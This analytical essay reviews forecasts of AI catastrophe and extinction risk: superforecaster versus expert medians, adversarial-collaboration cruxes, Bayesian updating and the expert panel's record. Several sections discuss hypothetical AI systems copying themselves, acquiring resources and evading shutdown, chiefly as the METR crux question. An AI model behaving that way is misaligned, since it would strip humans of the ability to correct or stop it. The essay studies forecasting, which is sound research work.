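These are the median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of people within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
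| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their probability that it would cause a catastrophe by then was nearly six times as high. Both groups considered AI the most likely single cause of extinction, but superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI.

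In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger at first wondered whether the organizers had learned anything by asking those two groups. But the public's 2% was as unstable as its estimate of total extinction risk, and it fell to 1 in 30 million in the "1-in-X" follow-up.

Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural dangers such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004%, so the experts did not exaggerate every small risk. Karger suggests that the groups agreed because past data give a reasonable base rate for such events.

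The two groups also had fairly similar expectations about what AI would be able to do. Experts expected a system with a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate under this assumption, but the increase may come from the question's wording instead. The new question asked about human extinction without saying that AI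 had to cause it, and the new medians match those given in the main tournament for extinction from all causes, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

The disagreement had little effect on the participants' priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

### How little the debate changed

The organizers hoped months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, would bring the two groups closer together. The table shows what happened to their median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100.

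| | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The difference between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities halved in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8, so multiplying each group's probability by the size of the loss still gives very different expected losses. The experts moved toward the superforecasters, who moved slightly away from the experts.

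Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this much change. News about AI safety during those months might have reassured the experts. The change was statistically significant, but the test treated the forecasts as independent when participants had been discussing them for months.

Many participants also left early. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include the last forecasts of people who missed the later debates. Including those forecasts could make the debates look less persuasive than they were. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much.

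His description of the arguments helps explain why so few people did. An expert might base a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Such exchanges persuaded neither side, but people were more willing to revise a forecast when someone pointed out a specific fact they had overlooked.

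### The best predictors gave lower estimates

Tournament participants who were better at predicting what other forecasters would say, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
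|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The best predictors among the AI experts gave a probability of extinction less than a tenth of their colleagues' and lower than the median superforecaster's. If they are also the best judges of AI risk, their forecasts are a strong reason to prefer the lower estimates.

However, the median of five people is the middle person's answer. If a quarter of all the AI experts gave 0.24% or less, five of them chosen at random would have a median that low roughly one time in ten. The general pattern is better supported, because it appears in both groups and for every source of risk. But those results aren't independent, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Anything that produced the pattern for AI would probably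 produce it for the others too.

### Skill, majority or knowledge of the other side

The most favorable explanation is that predicting people and predicting events require the same general skill. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on short-range questions, but she notes that nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. The tournament's short-run questions have not helped much to settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the questions that have resolved was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

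The pattern could also appear if nobody had special skill. Suppose a panel of ten contains sceptics, who put the risk of extinction at 0.5%, and worried members, who put it at 10%. None of the ten knows what the others think, but all have read a published estimate of 3%. Each predicts that the panel's median will be halfway between 3% and her own figure, so the sceptics predict 1.75% and the worried members predict 6.5%.

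| Panel | Actual median | Sceptics' error | Worried members' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sceptics, three worried members | 0.5% | 1.25 points | 6 points |
| Three sceptics, seven worried members | 10% | 8.25 points | 3.5 points |

All ten use the same method, but the majority side looks better at predicting people, regardless of the true risk of extinction.

Low estimates had this advantage in the tournament. The two groups that participants had to predict both had low medians, 3% for AI experts and about 0.4% for superforecasters. A participant who believed 10% and assumed that both groups agreed with her would be 7 points too high for the experts and 9.6 points too high for the superforecasters. A participant who believed 0.4% and made the same assumption would be 2.6 points too low for the experts and almost exactly right about the superforecasters. Nobody could be more than 3 points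 too low for either group, so a score based on percentage points would hardly penalize extreme sceptics.

A third possibility is that the best predictors understood the people they disagreed with. This would be a better reason to trust them, because someone who can accurately describe the other side's view has presumably considered it. The evidence is mixed, because superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but only by being better at predicting superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known each other's opinions.

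But experts had no similar advantage in predicting the views of experts, so familiarity may not be the full explanation. Superforecasters may therefore have understood the experts better than the experts understood them. However, 48 of the 80 experts did not specialize in AI, so many of them were predicting the views of people in another field.

The organizers could partly separate these explanations by comparing participants who gave the same probability of extinction. Among people who all said 1%, being closer to the majority can't explain why some predicted better than others. If the better predictors were also more accurate on questions that resolved, this would support the idea of a general skill. Without such a comparison, the link between good predictions and low estimates is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because a sceptical majority could produce the same link whatever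 the risk was.

### Whether distant dates make people careless

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This supports the idea that worried participants expected too many others to share their views. The proponents also made particularly extreme forecasts, but only about the distant future.

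Karger and colleagues favor receding accountability as the explanation. Four months of sharing arguments changed little, which would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners looking for the truth. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and are more careful when they might soon be proved wrong. Forecasters risk embarrassment if they make a wild claim about next year, but not if they make one about 2100.

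A simpler explanation also fits the contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts. A person who sincerely expects AI progress to accelerate may give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century. Karger himself says in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line.

Forecasters are less accountable for predictions about the distant future, but that should affect sceptics too, perhaps even more. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to criticise a forecaster who said 0.01%, whereas one who said 50% will look foolish if humanity is still here. So distance alone does not explain why the worried participants held the extreme views. Their overestimates of other people's forecasts don't need a special explanation either, since people often overestimate how common their own opinions are, as in the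 study of students asked to wear a "Repent" sign.

The organizers could test the theory more directly by telling half of the participants that independent reviewers would publish a critique of their long-range reasoning within a year. If accountability matters, those participants should give less extreme forecasts than the rest and predict other people's forecasts more accurately.

### Criticisms and replies

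Several participants described their experience in comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten most of his reasoning, and he found other people's notes hasty and hard to read. Another doubted that written comments posted days apart could settle complicated disagreements, and had wanted to set up calls.

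Karger agrees that the quality varied, and says some conversations "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing" about something they didn't understand. But he says experts and superforecasters put more effort into this tournament than into earlier studies of the subject, and that critics can always ask for more. The institute's later project is a better answer to the complaint. Its 22 participants each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone. Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

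The choice of experts is harder to defend. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. One commenter argued that joining a months-long forecasting tournament is much stranger for an expert than for a superforecaster. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could kill everyone.

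Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample, chosen from about 500 applicants, and says he would prefer to recruit from a clearly defined population. But he notes that the bias could also go the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Who took part affected the reciprocal scores as well as the medians, because everyone had to predict the participants' answers.

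The Unjournal (2024), an organization that publishes evaluations of research, reviewed the working paper. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the working paper and the journal article, the reviewers asked whether showing participants earlier estimates had anchored their answers and whether dropouts had biased the results. They also thought the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. A reader of the announcement had noticed that the superforecasters' 95% interval for total extinction risk was narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower end. Another reader explained that the interval covers only uncertainty about the group's median. It could be narrow even if every superforecaster was unsure about the risk, as long as their best guesses were close together.

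The organizers did not reply to the reviewers in writing, but the comparison found that the journal article, unlike the working paper, discussed the pros and cons of anonymity. In passages the comparison quotes, Karger and his co-authors concede that not keeping participants anonymous after the first stage may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. But the participant who had waited a week for feedback also complained that his teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" with whom he never formed a connection.

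Karger says he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute chose to survey 100 experts instead of asking them to argue online for four months. Since the tournament's first round of forecasts had been so similar to the last, he thought the institute could learn most of what it needed from the experts' initial answers.

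## Using questions that do resolve as evidence about those that do not

The tournament's short-run questions can bear on extinction in two ways. They show who forecasts well, which might help us decide whose estimate of extinction to trust. An event can also be evidence in itself. If an AI system copied itself to other computers and resisted attempts to shut it down, people would have reason to think extinction more likely, whether or not anyone had predicted it. (Choice matching also relies on short-run questions, but only to reward honesty.)

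### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
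|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four ratios multiply to about 65. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts on AI progress by 65 to 1. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains all four. If we count them as a single result of average strength, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

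Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no judgment: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or things that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. Human extinction has no trend to extend, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and these results don't show that their judgment adds much.

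### What a correlation near zero can rule out

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. This makes a strong relationship unlikely, but 38 questions measure skill too poorly to rule out a moderate one. Suppose a fifth of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then produce an observed correlation of 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation that small would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

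Adding participants would not fully solve the problem, because everyone would still be scored on the same 38 outcomes. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. Questions about very unlikely events also do little to distinguish between forecasters, as explained earlier.

Even a reliable ranking of the two groups would have a limited effect on the estimate of extinction risk. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% in the other group, so someone who trusted both equally might settle on the average, 1.7%. Trusting the experts three times as much would raise this to 2.3%, and trusting only them would raise it to 3%. Weighting the groups this way also assumes that people who are good at predicting test scores are good at predicting extinction, which the near-zero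 correlations do not support.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favor by nine, while a "no" would reduce them by only 8%.

### Forecasts over decades

Old long-range forecasts could show whether forecasting skill extends to long horizons, but few are good enough to score. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for such forecasts and learned little from them. Many were vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and even precise claims could be hard to check. For a 1967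 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the researchers found two sources with substantially different figures.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that experts in the Tetlock study beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some kinds of question, although they were much less accurate than over the first two years.

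AI experts' advantage on the short-run questions gives some reason to trust their long-range forecasts of AI progress. It is less clear that this advantage extends to forecasting whether AI will kill everyone. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and even there the result depended on a few events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

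### How far one result should move a credence

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Next year, evaluators will test whether AI systems can evade shutdown. She would raise her credence to 20% if they can and lower it to 5% if they can't. Her current credence must be the weighted average of the two, so if x is the chance that the systems can evade shutdown, then

0.10 = 0.20x + 0.05(1 − x)

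so x is 1/3, and the chance of the reassuring result is 2/3. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, her numbers conflict, because her credence should already be 12.5%.

Bayes' rule shows what else she must believe about the test:

P(alarming result given catastrophe) = 0.20 × (1/3) / 0.10 ≈ 67%

P(alarming result given no catastrophe) = 0.80 × (1/3) / 0.90 ≈ 30%

An alarming result is therefore 2.25 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and it moves her odds from 1:9 to 1:4. A reassuring result moves them from 1:9 to 1:19. A result that is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming should not change her credence, however dramatic it is.

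A question like this, which resolves soon and should change a forecaster's credence in a larger claim, is a crux. We can measure its value by how much learning the answer would improve her expected log score on the larger claim. In this example, the improvement is 0.026 points. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give the maximum improvement, 0.325 points, so the crux gives 8% of the maximum. The table compares it with two other possible events, for a forecaster who starts with a 10% credence in the catastrophe.

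| Event | Chance that it happens | Credence if it does | Credence if it does not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can evade shutdown in the test | 33% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| A rare but very alarming event | 1% | 50% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| A common but weak warning sign | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call events like the one in the second row red flags. A red flag would change her mind the most, but she will probably learn little by waiting for one.

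Consistency also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her mind. If her credence in a catastrophe is 0.1%, she can't think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% credence already averages out to 0.1%.

### Sceptics and worried participants look for cruxes

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together the 22 participants in the project described earlier. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organizers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

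The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. No one alive today could confirm that a collapse had lasted that long, so the participants looked for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030.

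Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four more carefully worded questions. For each question, they gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organizers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no" using the averaging rule in the example above.

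The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

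Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated why the group worried about AI risk relied more on theory. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory because there are no past examples to cite. Another said this was probably right, but that a long theoretical argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That reply depends on the superforecasters' records, which come mostly from questions that resolved within two years, and superforecasters have done worse than experts at predicting AI progress.

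### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. This was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The next best question was the most useful for only seven pairs.

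Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the pair for whom it had the median effect, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" from METR | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

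A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. A "no" would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues gave a "yes" a 22% chance, using the geometric mean of Yael's and Blake's odds, and reported that the gap should shrink by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and a "no" directly gives a reduction of 1.0 points. Rosenberg and colleagues probably got the higher figure by measuring the 5% on a log scale and then applying it to a gap in percentage points.

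Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points on average, because Yael's own probabilities are 0.315 for a "yes", which would widen it to 30.3 points, and 0.685 for a "no", which would narrow it to 19.2 (0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7). Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, so he expects Yael to become less worried and the gap to shrink to 20.9 points on average.

If two consistent people agree on the chance of a "yes", and the same person will be more worried whatever the answer, neither can expect the answer to shrink the gap between their risk estimates. An organizer who wants a question that brings people together therefore has to find one whose answer they disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40% because they disagree about whether AI will soon transform the economy, but who would nearly agree once they knew. The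 project found no real question like that.

Such questions can also test which group forecasts better. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance of a "yes" on the METR question and the median sceptic gave 1%, so a "yes" would favor the worried group by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favor the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival groups agree in advance to stake their reputations on such bets, and that somebody keep score so that people have a reason to honor them. A sceptic who had promised to move to 1% after a "yes" might then be less likely to find a reason not to.

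Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and respected AI safety researchers for the worried participants. Several commonly debated questions had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

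An organizer can't add up the values of these questions, because their answers are related. If AI can copy itself, it is also more likely to be able to write better AI. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so the questions together might close more of the gap than any single one.

### Cruxes that events have overtaken

Most of the questions resolve in 2030, but the answer to one of them, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, is almost certainly known already. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

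The median sceptic gave the mathematics question a 20% chance of a "yes", and the median worried participant gave it 10%. The answer was "yes", so the sceptics made the better forecast, but the result is weak evidence about catastrophe. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if the answer was "yes" and 0.10% if it was "no". The worried group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so if anything the breakthrough should have reassured them slightly.

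Another question concerned AI's forecasting skill. In the ForecastBench and Metaculus results described earlier, AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters. On those results, the question would resolve "yes" if it required AI to match them, but not if it required AI to clearly beat them. The worried group's median estimate of catastrophe was 26% if the question resolved "yes" and 21% if it resolved "no". The sceptics' median estimates were 0.2% and 0.1%.

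The question about METR can resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until December 31, 2030. Most of the expected agreement comes from a "no", so the agreement may take years to appear. Each year without a "yes" should still make people like Yael slightly less worried.

METR has also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out how people would interpret possible test results. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters were given several hypothetical results and predicted how fast AI would progress and how it would affect society. Asking in advance makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that a result supports what they already believed.

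### What the expert panel has found so far

The Forecasting Research Institute now has a more regular source of questions that resolve. Its *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied.

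Some of the panel's questions ask people to predict what the panel will think. The institute at first misreported the answers to one such question, then corrected its report after readers objected. The distinction between a person's own view and their prediction of the panel's view matters because someone who expects AI to transform society might still predict that most panelists will disagree.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If it happens, the experts' median date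 is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. In 2025, the largest share of superforecasters thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards. By 2026, the largest share expected a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

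Todd, a member of the panel, has compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The table combines his comparisons with two from the institute's reports.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks AI can complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take human experts | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
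| AI's score on difficult mathematics problems (FrontierMath) by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI's score on difficult programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
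| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% chance (median expert) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

These questions are one member's selection plus a few others, so they don't measure the panel's overall accuracy. But the panel underestimated AI progress on nearly all of them, as the tournament's forecasters had. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

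The panel's record is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than most forecasters think, but a weaker reason to raise estimates of extinction risk. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, both the sceptics and the worried participants already thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. When they assumed that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rose only to 0.5%, while the median worried participant's was 26%.

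Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that AI dangerous enough to kill everyone will arrive only after 2100. Sceptics who relied on this argument have reason to reconsider. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

The institute could now ask the superforecasters from 2022 whether their estimates of extinction risk have changed. In 2023, the median sceptic gave only a 5% chance that the superforecasters' median estimate would reach 5% by 2030. If it did, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate of catastrophe to 1%.
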